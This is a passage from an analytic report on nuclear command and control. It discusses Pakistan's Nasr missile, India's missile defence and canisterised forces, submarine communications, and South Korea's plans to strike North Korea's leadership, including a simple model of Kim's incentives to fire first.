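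Ahmed finds no sign that Pakistan has reorganised its conventional forces to fight alongside nuclear weapons, which he would expect if it meant to use the Nasr as ordinary artillery. In 2016 he also doubted that Pakistan had enough plutonium for 32 missiles, four for each Indian battle group. With an inefficient warhead design, that force might need about 256 kg, and he put Pakistan's stock at 150 to 190 kg. He thought eight missiles more plausible, and a force that small is easier to control from the centre.

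Official statements can't settle whether Pakistan delegates launch authority in advance, because they serve two audiences. Pakistan wants Washington to believe that its weapons are secure, and denying delegation helps with that. It also wants Indian generals to worry that a border war might get out of hand, so silence about wartime procedures is useful. The same tension appears in Khan's 2019 essay, which predicts that control of deployed weapons could shift towards partial pre-delegation, yet concludes that the Strategic Plans Division keeps central control "under all circumstances". These claims could both be true if central command writes the standing instructions and the field commander only follows them.

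No public evidence shows that Pakistan has pre-delegated the authority to launch a Nasr or any other nuclear weapon, though it has the legal power to do so. Khan, Narang and the Indian analysts inferred their predictions from the weapon's range and purpose, and from what other states did. Past crises also provide little evidence. Kerr and Nikitin note that there were no reports of Pakistan mating warheads with missiles even in 2001-02, but that was nearly a decade before the first Nasr test.

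### The missile and the dispute in 2025-26

The Nasr has become a mature weapon, with 15 reported tests by Kristensen and colleagues' count. They list Gujranwala, Okara and Pano Aqil as possible bases. US intelligence has described it as deployed since 2013, while Kristensen and colleagues write that Pakistan's tactical missiles were not yet deployed in 2015. These accounts may differ partly because "deployed" can mean that army units own the missile or that they have taken it into the field. Kidwai said in 2015 that the army's strategic forces had received it.

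Pakistan also has more plutonium than it did when Ahmed wrote. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 580 kg at the start of 2024, more than twice what his 32-missile force would need. That would be enough for a larger battlefield force, although their estimate of Pakistan's whole arsenal has not risen since 2023.

Pakistan has not retreated from the policy. In 2023 Kidwai described the reach of its nuclear weapons as "from zero meters to 2750 kilometers", and in 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected it to keep developing battlefield nuclear weapons. But when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, India attacked with missiles and aircraft and did not send armoured brigades across the border, which was the situation Pakistan had built the Nasr for. Pakistan then created an Army Rocket Force for conventional missiles.

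## 2006 to 2026: India's missile defence, warning radars and more ready nuclear forces

Between 2006 and 2026, Indian engineers worked to automate missile defence, and India made its nuclear missiles quicker to launch. Different rules govern the interceptors and the nuclear missiles, but the two may share radars. Some of the nuclear missiles may also no longer need hours of assembly before launch, a delay that used to protect India from acting on a false alarm.

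### Interceptors and radars

The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's weapons developer, built the missile defence in two phases. Lieutenant General V.K. Saxena wrote in January 2018 for the Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank, that Phase I was to stop missiles with ranges of up to 2,000 km, and Phase II those with ranges of 2,000 to 5,000 km. Phase I covers Pakistan's Ghauri and most of its Shaheen missiles, but not the longest-range Shaheen, which can fly 2,750 km.

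Each phase has two layers. An upper interceptor meets the incoming missile at the edge of space, and if it misses, a lower one can intercept the missile inside the atmosphere. In Phase I, the upper interceptor works at heights of about 50 to 80 km, and the lower one, the Advanced Air Defence (AAD) missile, works up to 30 km.

In the first test, in November 2006, an interceptor hit a Prithvi-II missile about 48 km up, according to ThePrint's *Phase 2 of ballistic missile defence completed, India in elite group* (2026). In December 2017, an AAD interceptor scored a direct hit 15 km up. The first Phase II interceptor, the AD-1, first flew on 2 November 2022, according to Kajal and Udoshi's *India test-flies indigenous AD-1 missile*, and was first tested against a target missile in July 2024. Two interceptors completed the Phase II development trials on 10 and 11 June 2026 by bringing down ballistic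 missiles, one inside the atmosphere and one above it. Saxena gives 2016 as the original completion date.

ThePrint concludes that India can now defend itself against intercontinental missiles. This claim goes a little beyond the system's stated design, because intercontinental missiles are usually defined as having a range of at least 5,500 km. Work has begun on a third phase to defend against manoeuvring hypersonic weapons and missiles that carry several warheads.

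India acquired its first warning radar, the Green Pine, from Israel in 2002 and has reportedly deployed two, according to *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* (Ramana and Borja, 2019). DRDO then developed a version called Swordfish, which can detect very small targets at 600 to 800 km, according to Army Technology. It later developed an Indian radar with a longer range. A Swordfish at Ambala, the base in the earlier warning-time example, would have enough range to cover much of Pakistan, though the horizon would still delay detection.

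It is less clear how much of this system is in operation today. The Week's *India's Ballistic Missile Defence upgraded* (2026) repeats another outlet's claim that Phase I already covers Delhi and Mumbai. But according to Indian Military Review, Phase I was complete in January 2020 but still needed government approval for Delhi, after which installation would take three to four years. Both accounts can be true only if approval came soon afterwards, and the government has not announced a working system over either city.

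### One interception, second by second

An interception begins when a long-range radar detects a rising object. Computers at a mission control centre combine the tracks from several radars, assess whether the object is a hostile missile, and predict where it will land. Rahman (2025) notes that an attacker may release decoys, so the system has to identify the real threat before it calculates an interception point. The centre then assigns the target to a launch battery and to a second radar, which tracks it more precisely. After the interceptor takes off, this radar sends it corrections over a data link until a seeker in its nose finds the target.

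The table applies these steps to a missile flying the 690 km from Islamabad to Delhi on an ordinary path, with the earlier flight time of 495 seconds and warning delay of 110 seconds. If air resistance is ignored, the missile is about 50 seconds from impact when it falls through an altitude of 80 km and about 8 seconds from impact at 15 km. The table also assumes that the interceptors climb straight up at an average of 1 km a second, so the times are approximate.

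| Seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 87 | The missile rises into the radar's view |
| 110 | Computers have a track and a predicted impact point |
| 365 | Last moment to fire the upper interceptor |
| 445 | Upper interceptor meets the missile at 80 km |
| 472 | Last moment to fire the lower interceptor |
| 487 | Lower interceptor meets the missile at 15 km |
| 495 | Impact |

A commander would have just over four minutes, from 110 to 365 seconds after the target's launch, to check the warning and approve the first shot. Grevatt's *India advances Phase II BMD interceptor* reports that in the July 2024 test, the interceptor took off four minutes after the target. That is well within the window, so a person can make the first decision to fire.

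The second shot is harder because, if the upper interceptor misses at 445 seconds, the crew has 27 seconds to recognise the miss and launch the lower one. An alert officer might manage this for one missile but not for ten arriving together. The practical alternatives are to let software order the second shot or to decide beforehand to fire an interceptor from each layer at every incoming missile. Both count as automation as this report uses the term.

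A depressed trajectory removes most of the spare time. The simulated 611 km flight lasted 312 seconds and peaked at 54 km, barely inside the upper interceptor's altitude range. With only the lower layer available, the battery would have to fire by about 281 seconds into the flight, less than three minutes after the first usable track. Confirming the warning and reaching the prime minister would take four minutes under the earlier allowances, so the prime minister could not approve the shot, and an officer at the control centre would need the authority in advance.

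Merging radar tracks, predicting an impact point and steering an interceptor must always be automatic, because no person can do them by hand at these speeds. Assigning interceptors to targets also has to be automatic once there are more than a few missiles. The decision to begin firing can stay with a person, provided that person is on duty in the control centre.

Indian descriptions of the system match this division fairly well. Indian Military Review reports that ten computers at the control centre run simultaneously to classify and assign targets and assess whether an interception worked. The centre advises the commander but can also decide how many interceptors to use. In an AAD trial described by The Hindu, the main centre was at Hyderabad, more than 1,000 km from the launch site, and a second centre was at the site. The commander received a combined picture of the airspace, and the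 centre issued the order to engage. DRDO announced that the centre had controlled the whole sequence "from target detection to destruction", but did not say whether the commander had to approve the shot.

### Akashteer and Sudarshan Chakra

Akashteer is an automated network that the Indian army uses against aircraft, drones and other targets at lower altitudes. Built by the state-owned Bharat Electronics, it combines reports from many radars into one picture and passes targets to gun and missile crews. It was in service during the fighting of May 2025. Its name is easily confused with that of Akash, an anti-aircraft missile with a range of 30 km, which Kumbar (2025) describes as a cornerstone of India's air defence.

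Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a much larger plan, Sudarshan Chakra, on 15 August 2025, with a target date of 2035. Electronics For You describes a national grid that would detect, track, assess and neutralise threats from the air, through computer networks and across the radio spectrum. In January 2026, *Mission Sudarshan Chakra* (Chinoy and Minhas, 2026) still described a "possible architecture" and a roadmap. Some parts that the grid might connect, such as Akashteer and the Akash batteries, already exist, but the grid itself had only been announced at that point and its design was still unsettled.

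In 2018, before the name was in use, Saxena called for a command system that would link the sensors and weapons of air defence and missile defence "into one seamless loop". If India builds it, one program could decide which of several batteries should fire at a cruise or ballistic missile. A false track could then spread to every battery at once, whereas separate systems might not all have shown it.

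### Missiles that can keep their warheads

India's nuclear missiles used to need assembly before launch. The Hindu reported that, by some accounts, crews brought warheads and launchers together during the 2001-02 standoff but did not join them. A canister protects a missile well enough for the warhead to stay attached permanently, and the crew can fire the missile straight from the canister.

The evidence that India keeps warheads on its land missiles is indirect. *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea?*, in India's World, recounts an argument Narang made in 2018. DRDO had described the canisterised Agni-V as ready to launch "from anywhere at anytime", and its film of a January 2015 test showed the canister's seal unbroken until launch. Narang inferred that India might no longer store its force disassembled. The Federation of American Scientists' *India's Nuclear Arsenal Takes A Big Step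 Forward*, from December 2021, cites interviews in which former senior officials reportedly suggested that crews could release some weapons meant for Pakistan "within seconds or minutes". The Federation of American Scientists (2024) judged that India appeared to be "pre-mating" some warheads. None of this proves that India has a nuclear-armed Agni on standby today, since a canister can also hold a missile without a nuclear warhead.

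The Agni-V can reach China. The canisterised Agni-Prime (Agni-P) matters more for Pakistan because it has a shorter range and may replace the older Agni-I and Agni-II. India tested the Agni-Prime twice in 2021 and launched one from a railway car in September 2025. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said the launcher could travel on the national rail network and fire at short notice.

A missile train is harder to find than a fixed base but also harder to command. Its crew may be hundreds of kilometres from headquarters, on a line that civilian trains use, with a complete missile on board. They need guards, a radio link that works on the move, and a rule for what to do if the link fails. If the warhead is already fitted, only codes and discipline prevent an unauthorised launch. If it is stored elsewhere, a truck or another train has to bring it during a crisis, and the enemy might see the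 delivery.

India tested an Agni-V with several independently aimed warheads on 11 March 2024, and Kristensen and Korda report that it has since fielded the missile. They warn that such missiles encourage early use, because a single enemy warhead can destroy a launcher and every warhead on it. An Agni-V may carry up to three warheads, and the crew needs target data for each one before it fires. Planners have to prepare these data in peacetime. The leader then picks a plan and the missile's computer carries it out, which is an old form of automation.

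The change in readiness also worries Pakistan because it could make Indian preparations for an attack harder to detect. When Indian technicians had to bring warheads and missiles together, Pakistani intelligence had some chance of noticing. The Federation of American Scientists expects that widespread use of loaded canisters would remove this signal, and that Pakistan would respond by shortening its own launch procedures. It cites Clary and Narang's 2019 argument that India might be able to attack Pakistan's nuclear forces "with few indications" beforehand. Pakistani planners have to consider what the weapons could do, even if India intends no such attack.

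### How many warheads are ready

SIPRI's figure of 12 deployed Indian warheads is an outside estimate that India's defence ministry has not confirmed. Clark (2026), in *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine*, notes that SIPRI attached "considerable uncertainty" to the number. Each of India's first two missile submarines can carry 12 short-range K-15 missiles, so the estimate matches a full load on one submarine.

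A Pakistani think tank, CISS (2026), calculates that India could deploy as many as 72 warheads: 24 on eight Agni-V launchers, 12 on each of the first two submarines and 24 on the third. CISS presents this as a maximum and accepts that India has not deployed that many. To reach it, India would have to load every Agni-V fully and arm all three submarines at once, although at least one submarine will usually be in port for maintenance.

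The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) argues that deployment normally means a warhead is mated to its missile and ready for immediate use, and that media reports confuse this state of alert with the ordinary operation of strategic platforms. This is a fair criticism of some headlines, but it does not answer SIPRI's concern, because a submarine on a real deterrent patrol could not retaliate without warheads on board.

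### A submarine that can't be reached

In 1984 General K. Sundarji, a prominent advocate of an Indian bomb, warned that land missiles could be tied reliably into a command system but missile submarines "pose serious problems" (quoted in Ramana and Borja). India built them anyway because a submarine is the weapon most likely to survive a first strike. INS Arihant completed its first deterrent patrol in November 2018, and India quietly commissioned its third boat, INS Aridhaman, on 3 April 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to StratNews Global's *India Now Has A Deployed Nuclear Deterrent At Sea, Or Does It?*, the boats answer to the Strategic Forces Command, not the navy.

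Seawater conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves. For each skin depth that a wave travels through the water, its strength falls to about 37 per cent of what it was. In ordinary seawater the skin depth in metres is roughly

δ = 250/√f

where f is the frequency in cycles per second. An ordinary shortwave signal at 10 million cycles has a skin depth of 8 centimetres, so it is useless under water. At 20,000 cycles, in the very low frequency band, the skin depth is about 1.8 metres. A powerful transmitter on shore can then reach an antenna some ten or fifteen metres down.

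A submarine receives an order by trailing a wire or a buoy at that depth while the hull stays deeper. The crew listens at set times or continuously. Very low frequency radio carries little information, so the order has to be a short coded message, which the crew checks against codes on board to confirm that it is genuine. The crew can't reply without transmitting, which might reveal the boat's position, so the commander on shore may not know whether the message arrived and normally repeats it.

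India has a very low frequency station, INS Kattabomman, in Tamil Nadu. In *The significance of Arihant*, the retired admiral Arun Prakash took Arihant's first patrol as proof that the navy's long-range underwater radio worked. But the masts of such a station are large and fixed, and an enemy planning a decapitation strike would have good reason to attack them as well as Delhi. The former diplomat Shyam Saran said in 2013 that India had hardened, redundant communications and an alternate command authority, but he did not describe how either would reach a submerged boat.

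Keeping warheads separate from missiles does not work well at sea. Singh (2026), in *Practice Makes Deterrence*, argues that if India waited until a crisis to load the warheads, the enemy might see the work and regard it as escalation, or attack the boats in port. Prakash writes that the missiles go to sea with warheads already fitted, which removes the scientists from the chain and gives custody to the captain. Electronic locks take the scientists' place and are meant to prevent an accidental launch while letting the crew obey a valid order at once. According to Saran, India also has a two-person rule for access to weapons. Singh wants crews to be better vetted and trained.

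The strength of these controls depends on where the unlocking code is, which India has not disclosed.

| Arrangement | If contact is lost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Code arrives with the launch order | The crew can't fire | India fails to retaliate |
| Code is on board, but firing needs an order | The crew can fire but has no permission | Officers break the rule together |
| Code is on board with instructions for loss of contact | The crew may fire if the conditions are met | Officers mistake a radio failure for a war |

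Only the last arrangement is pre-delegation. The second gives the crew the physical ability to fire, which Narang would count as delegation.

South Asian Voices suggests that electronic locks might preserve political control even if a loaded submarine's crew can fire after a strike on the leadership. Singh accepts the need for loaded missiles but sees no need for letters like those on British submarines. India is large enough to hide land-based weapons, and its no-first-use policy means it does not have to respond at once, so a surviving leader could spend hours or days restoring contact. This argument is persuasive if a lawful successor and a transmitter both survive. Otherwise, the submarine's missiles would be safe from misuse but unavailable for retaliation.

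One remark suggests that Indian planners once accepted a prepared plan for such a case. In the 1990s V.S. Arunachalam, a former scientific adviser to the prime minister, said that if Delhi were destroyed, a certain theatre commander would take a book of instructions from a safe and follow it "step-by-step". Ramana and Borja take the remark from a study by the political scientist Stephen Rosen. The arrangement sounds like pre-delegation to an officer, although the book might have told him to find a successor first. The remark also predates the 2003 doctrine and concerned commanders on land, so it is weak evidence about submarines now.

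The short range of the submarines' current missiles limits what an order could achieve. The K-15 flies about 700 to 750 km. Prakash puts Islamabad 2,500 km from the middle of the Bay of Bengal, where the boats would be safest, so a submarine armed with K-15s would first have to sail around India to the Arabian Sea. The K-4, with a range of 3,500 km, would solve this problem, but it was still in testing in mid-2026. Until it enters service, India will depend mainly on its land missiles for a prompt response to Pakistan.

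### Would automatic defence lead to automatic retaliation?

Two of the links between India's missile defence and its nuclear weapons are already visible. The first is the radar, which supplies the track a battery needs to fire and also warns the prime minister that a missile is heading for Delhi. Ramana and Borja presume that early-warning data will reach the nuclear command system. The second is the Strategic Forces Command, which manages the nuclear arsenal and which Saxena names as the intended user of the missile defence. His list of unfinished work includes "codes, authorisations and decision formats". If India followed that plan, the same headquarters would have to run a missile defence that reacts in minutes while managing nuclear weapons that are supposed to wait.

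In 2017 the strategist Bharat Karnad argued that canisterised Agni missiles can be fired quickly enough for India to launch on warning, and even to strike first if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack. He considered this a benefit. A government that accepted his view would want the fastest possible confirmation of an attack, and the missile defence computers would be the obvious source. On the earlier figures, it would still have to make much of the decision beforehand.

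But if software fires an interceptor at a false track, India loses an expensive missile and perhaps an aircraft, whereas firing an Agni nuclear missile by mistake may start a nuclear war. Governments can sensibly automate interceptors and refuse to automate nuclear launches, even when both use the same radar. Interceptors also have to fire before impact to be useful, while retaliation can come afterwards.

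India's no-first-use policy reinforces this difference. Under it, leaders can respond to a radar warning by taking shelter and alerting the forces, but not by launching weapons. The armed forces' 2017 doctrine gives the final decision to the prime minister alone. Saran has also described regular drills that prepared for surprise attacks while keeping to no first use. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, SIPRI, 2026) finds that Indian officials have published almost nothing on AI in nuclear command, so the case for separation rests on doctrine rather than technical disclosure.

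A working shield could modestly reduce the pressure to automate. If Delhi had a reasonable chance of surviving the first missiles, its leaders would have less reason to give anyone else the authority to retaliate. But if each of the two layers independently stopped 70 per cent of the missiles it faced, about 9 per cent would still get through both. The chance of stopping all of ten missiles would be 0.91¹⁰, or 39 per cent. No government could rely on those odds to keep its leader alive, and they would be worse against the Ababeel, a missile with several warheads that Pakistan is developing.

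India's missile defence and nuclear forces are therefore separate in the decision to launch, but it is doubtful that their radars and headquarters are separate. No public evidence shows that India plans to launch on warning or has connected its missile defence to a nuclear launch order. However, India could now abandon restraint more easily. In 2003 a government that wanted to fire on a radar warning would first have had to rebuild its storage system, because three organisations held the parts of each weapon. With loaded canisters, it would need to change only its orders and codes.

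## Since 2013: South Korean and US plans to strike North Korea's leadership

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but since 2016 it has openly planned to answer a North Korean nuclear attack by killing Kim Jong Un and his commanders. India and Pakistan have never announced such a plan against each other. Kim therefore has a more specific reason than Indian and Pakistani leaders to worry about what would happen to his arsenal if he died.

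### The three-part plan

In 2010, North Korea sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and shelled Yeonpyeong Island. Under Park Geun-hye, who became president in 2013, South Korea began spending heavily on what it calls the three-axis system, according to Panda (2024), in *Missiles, Preemption, and the Risk of Nuclear War on the Korean Peninsula*. Asia Economy's *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop* gives the official definitions from 2022:

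- Kill Chain would find and destroy North Korean missiles before launch, once South Korea had confirmed signs of an attack. The government describes this as self-defence.
- Korea Air and Missile Defense would intercept the missiles that North Korea managed to fire.
- Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation would destroy North Korea's command headquarters as well as the source of the attack.

*North Korea's Nuclear Use Doctrine*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, dates the system to 2016, when South Korea added the punishment plan after North Korea's fifth nuclear test. A source quoted by the Carnegie Endowment said Pyongyang would be "reduced to ashes and removed from the map". In September 2017, South Korea's defence minister, Song Young-moo, announced that a special unit for killing the North's leaders would be ready by the end of the year.

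Under Kill Chain, South Korea would fire first if it judged that an attack was coming, while under the punishment plan it would fire only after an attack. A North Korean leader who prepared no attack should be safe under both plans. But the same missiles can serve either plan, so Kim can't tell from a launcher which one its crew would follow.

Moon Jae-in, president from 2017 to 2022, renamed the punishment plan "Overwhelming Response" while he pursued diplomacy with Kim. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, restored the old name.

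### The weapons and their headquarters

South Korea's main strike weapons are the Hyunmoo ballistic and cruise missiles. The heaviest, the Hyunmoo-5, is a "bunker buster" for deeply buried targets, and South Korean media put its warhead at about eight tonnes. Even a small nuclear weapon of 10 kilotons releases more than a thousand times as much energy, so a Hyunmoo-5 has to land very close to the right bunker. The plan to kill Kim therefore depends at least as much on knowing where he is as on the missile.

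South Korea is also developing the Cheonryong, an air-launched missile. Σταύρου (2026) reported in *Cheonryong* that the missile's main purpose is to hit the shelters of the North's leaders and that it passed a test in June 2026 after two failures.

The Yoon government wanted one headquarters to run all three parts of the plan. Janes (2022) reported that the defence ministry first mentioned a Strategic Command that July, and South Korea opened it on 1 October 2024. The ministry's *Defense Innovation 4.0* lists the new command alongside a plan to make the three-part system "intelligent" with AI. South Korea, like North Korea, is under pressure to automate, because its officers would have to find a launcher, decide that it was about to fire, and hit it within minutes.

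The United States has tried to keep some influence over how South Korea would use these weapons. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the allies agreed to connect South Korea's planned Strategic Command closely with their Combined Forces Command. Panda writes that South Korea's habit of responding disproportionately, combined with an independent strike force, worries Washington. In January 2024, for example, South Korea fired 400 artillery rounds after North Korea fired 200 near the border.

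### President Lee keeps the missiles

Lee Jae Myung, who became president in June 2025, wants better relations with the North but has kept the three-part plan. Asia Economy reported that strengthening the plan was among the subjects of a meeting he held with military commanders in March 2026.

On 8 October 2026, Lee watched South Korea's first test of a hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that separates from its rocket and then manoeuvres at low altitude. His spokesperson said it could make surprise precision strikes on critical targets anywhere on the peninsula. The Korea Times' *S. Korea conducts 1st test launch of hypersonic glide vehicle* (2026) describes the test as an apparent response to a mine blast in September that severely injured two South Korean soldiers. Lee then inspected a Hyunmoo-5, and his office named the missile in a press statement for the first time. Earlier governments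 had called it only a "high-power missile".

Honrada (2026), in *South Korea's hypersonic leap runs into North Korea's nuclear wall*, doubts that hypersonic weapons can overcome hardened missile sites and a doctrine of pre-delegated nuclear use. If officers already have authority to fire once Kim is dead, killing him faster would still leave them able to launch.

Lee also wants South Korea to command its own forces in wartime, a role that would go to a US general under the present arrangement. The transfer would probably give Seoul more say over when to carry out Kill Chain. Progress has been slow. Bahk (2026) reports in *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* that the allies postponed the meeting at which Seoul had hoped to advance the transfer.

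### What the United States adds

US officials have also threatened to end Kim's rule, but only in response to a nuclear attack. The allied defence ministers first included the warning in their annual joint statement in November 2022, as Jang reported in *SCM Joint Statement First Mentions 'End of Kim Jong-un Regime'*. The warning also covered attacks with tactical nuclear weapons. The 2023 statement, published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, repeated that a nuclear attack "will result in the end of the Kim regime". The wording leaves open whether the United States would use nuclear weapons to end the regime.

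Under President Trump, the phrase has disappeared from the allies' joint statements, including the Pentagon's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2025) and one that their Nuclear Consultative Group issued in December 2025. The Korea Times' *US reaffirms extended deterrence commitment to S. Korea* (2025) suggests that the allies may have dropped it to help Trump resume talks with Kim. The Pentagon's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026), from June, also omits it but repeats the US promise to defend South Korea with the full range of US capabilities, including nuclear ones. Kim has little reason to plan as if the allies had withdrawn the threat, since they have only left it out of their statements.

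Joint exercises affect Kim's estimate of when an attack might come. In table-top exercises, the allies rehearse decisions for a nuclear crisis and practise combining South Korean conventional forces with US nuclear ones. The large annual exercises involve forces that could take part in a real attack. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) notes that the United States spent about a month assembling ships and aircraft before its 2026 attack on Iran. It adds that Pyongyang has long treated any US build-up as a possible prelude to war, even when the stated purpose is training.

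In August 2026, Trump ordered a reduction in the exercises, calling them an "inappropriate and hostile" signal. That month's exercise, Ulchi Freedom Shield, ended on the 21st instead of the 27th, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026* (2026). Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, dismissed the reduction as meaningless. Lee had said that South Korea did not intend to use the exercises to attack (The Jerusalem Post's *South Korea's Lee backs self-defense, says drills not aimed at North Korea*). On 4 December, Lee's nominee for the country's top military post said that the exercises should adapt better to changing conditions (The Korea Herald's *JCS chief nominee says joint drills with US should reflect changing security* (2026)).

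The United States has also sought what it calls "left-of-launch" methods to disable missiles before they fly, which might include cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear command system. Panda thinks outsiders may exaggerate what these methods can do, but expects Pyongyang to take them seriously. These methods could cut Kim off from his forces without harming him, which would affect the missile crews in much the same way as his death.

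### Kim's choices

North Korea's 2013 nuclear law allowed nuclear use only on the final order of the supreme commander, Kim. Under such a rule, one accurate strike on his bunker could achieve more than hundreds of strikes on launchers, because crews with working missiles would have no order to fire them. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* finds no institution in North Korea able to fill the gap if Kim died.

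Kim could respond by firing early, since a leader who expects to lose control within the hour gains nothing by saving his weapons. He could delegate launch authority, so that his death would not prevent retaliation. Or he could order a retaliation plan in advance and announce it, as North Korea did in a 2022 law providing for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack disables its command system. Delegation or a prepared plan can deter a decapitation strike only if the enemy knows about it, at least in outline.

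South Korea's plans to kill Kim are a likely cause of North Korea's 2022 law, but probably not the only one. 38 North judges that South Korea's threats were probably a major driver of Pyongyang's talk of automatic retaliation and of "preempting preemption". Part of the evidence is that North Korea passed the law four months after Yoon took office. But the punishment plan was already six years old by then, and Kim had announced his tactical nuclear weapons programme in 2021, while the more conciliatory Moon was president. The political scientist Do Young Lee, in *Growing Divergence*, lists other possible causes, including weaker trust in China, the declining value of North Korean artillery against a modernised South, and Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine.

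Delegation would require Kim to trust his officers, and his record suggests that he does not. He removed the chief of the general staff, Ri Yong Ho, in July 2012, and five men served as defence minister between April 2012 and the middle of 2015. South Korea's intelligence service said that he had one of them, Hyon Yong Chol, executed. Such reports are not always reliable. South Korean officials also reported the execution of another general, Ri Yong Gil, in early 2016, but he reappeared a few months later. The dismissals are better established. Frequent rotation stops a general from building a following, but a general who can launch a nuclear missile has power over Kim even without followers.

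APLN also finds little sign that Kim has shared launch authority. It warns that delegation could let lower commanders turn against him, but considers a coup a distant possibility. If Kim agrees that a coup is unlikely, delegation is less dangerous for him than the dismissals imply. He could also limit it to a few trusted officers, or withhold it until a crisis, as Arceneaux's theory predicts for rulers who face both a stronger neighbour and threats at home.

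### When firing first becomes the better choice

A simple calculation shows how much depends on Kim's beliefs. Suppose he cares only about his regime's survival and must either wait or fire first. If he waits and no attack comes, the regime survives. If he waits and the allies attack, it survives with probability s. If he fires first, there is certainly a war, and the regime survives with probability f. Let p be his estimate of the chance that an attack is imminent. Waiting then gives a survival chance of

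(1 − p) + p × s

Firing first is better when this is less than f, which means when

p > (1 − f)/(1 − s)

Suppose Kim thinks his regime has a 5 per cent chance of surviving if he waits and the allies attack, and a 20 per cent chance if he fires first. These invented numbers illustrate a situation in which both outcomes are terrible for him.

| Kim's estimate that an attack is imminent | Survival if he waits | Survival if he fires first | Better choice |
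|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 20% | Wait |
| 50% | 52.5% | 20% | Wait |
| 80% | 24% | 20% | Wait |
| 90% | 14.5% | 20% | Fire |

Kim's choice would change only if he thought an attack was at least about 84 per cent likely, even though he expects it to destroy him. The next table shows how that threshold moves when his other beliefs change.

| What Kim believes | s | f | He fires if p exceeds |
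|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 20% | 84% |
| Hidden missiles or delegated authority would help the regime survive an attack | 15% | 20% | 94% |
| Nuclear strikes on ports and airfields would stop an invasion | 5% | 40% | 63% |
| Firing first would bring certain punishment and gain nothing | 5% | 5% | Never |

South Korea's plans affect this calculation in opposite ways. The punishment plan and the US threat lower f, which makes firing first less attractive. Missile defence also lowers f, because fewer North Korean warheads would get through, and it does so without threatening Kim's life. *S. Korea deploys next-generation missile defense system as N. Korean threat escalates* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that South Korea deployed a new defence system in August 2026. But Park (2026), in *South Korea's missile defense push raises new questions over wartime stocks*, questions whether the country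 could replace its interceptors fast enough in a long war while its factories also fill foreign orders. Kill Chain makes firing first more attractive, because a surprise attack would leave Kim with fewer missiles, which lowers s, and visible preparations for it raise p.

Kim would also have to estimate p from poor information. APLN notes that North Korea has limited means of detecting a small attack with cruise missiles. He would therefore have to rely heavily on exercises, aircraft movements and public statements, all of which he could misread.

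### Does the threat prevent war or provoke it?

The case for threatening Kim personally is that he may value his own life and rule more than anything else South Korea could destroy. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it can make that threat with conventional missiles, without needing an American president to risk a US city. An article in Breaking Defense (2025) argues for precise strikes that would disrupt the regime's ability to escalate, but only as a last resort and on clear signs of imminent nuclear use.

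Doubts about US protection give South Koreans some reason to want a deterrent of their own. In one poll cited by Do Young Lee, the share who believed the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them, even if North Korea could hit the US mainland, fell from 51.3 per cent in 2023 to 39.3 per cent in 2024. Across three polls in 2024, an average of 69.9 per cent wanted South Korea to have nuclear weapons, although in one of them support dropped by 16 to 21 percentage points when interviewers mentioned consequences such as sanctions. The three-part plan may reassure people, but apparently not enough to remove the demand for a bomb.

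Panda's objection draws on the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", which the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1958. Schelling's example was a householder who meets a burglar at night when both have guns. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to and knows the other thinks the same of him.

In Korea, this might begin with a border clash that leaves Kim 60 per cent sure that an attack is coming. He moves his missiles out of their shelters to protect them. South Korean officers see the launchers moving, think the North is preparing to fire, and put their own missile crews on alert. Kim learns of the alert and raises his estimate to 85 per cent, just past the threshold in the starting case. Both governments took precautions that seemed sensible, and neither wanted a war.

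The way South Korea has based its missiles also gives it a reason to fire early. Eveleth (2026), in *KTSSMing Them Softly*, used satellite images to identify bunkers for 304 short-range missiles, built in 2024 at three bases near Seoul. The bunkers are above ground and close together. He estimates that one 10-kiloton warhead on a typical North Korean missile would have a better than 99 per cent chance of destroying every bunker at a base, so three warheads could destroy the whole force. Eveleth concludes that South Korea most likely intends to fire these missiles before North Korea can hit them.

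They have a range of 180 km and their bases are more than 200 km from Pyongyang, so they threaten artillery and launchers near the border but can't reach Kim there. In the first minutes of a mass launch, however, North Korean officers might not be able to tell whether the missiles were aimed at those forces or at Kim.

Whether the plan deters Kim or provokes him depends largely on whether he thinks restraint will keep him alive. The punishment plan gives him a reason for restraint, since South Korea would carry it out only after an attack. Kill Chain weakens that reason, because South Korea could mistake a North Korean defensive move for preparation to launch. North Korea has made such mistakes more likely by placing nuclear-capable missiles among ordinary artillery units near the border. The Institute for the Study of War expects this to lengthen South Korea's target list and make its commanders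 hesitate, in case a strike on what looks like conventional artillery sets off nuclear retaliation.

Panda proposes that South Korea state that it would not launch a massive pre-emptive attack on the North's nuclear forces early in a war, and that the United States promise not to interfere with nuclear command systems. Both countries would still threaten a "swift, overwhelming, and decisive" response to nuclear use. Kim could not verify either promise, and the missiles would remain in place. But if the promises made him think an imminent attack was even modestly less likely, that could be enough to keep him from firing in a crisis.

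## Since 2017: tracking mobile missiles with satellites and AI

To carry out Kill Chain, South Korea would have to know where North Korea's missile launchers were. India would face the same problem if it tried to disarm Pakistan. Both attacks would be counterforce strikes, meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Pakistan and North Korea keep most of their missiles on trucks and rely on an enemy failing to find them all. Since 2017, analysts have argued over whether better sensors and AI are making that too risky.

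### How launchers hide and how an attacker looks for them

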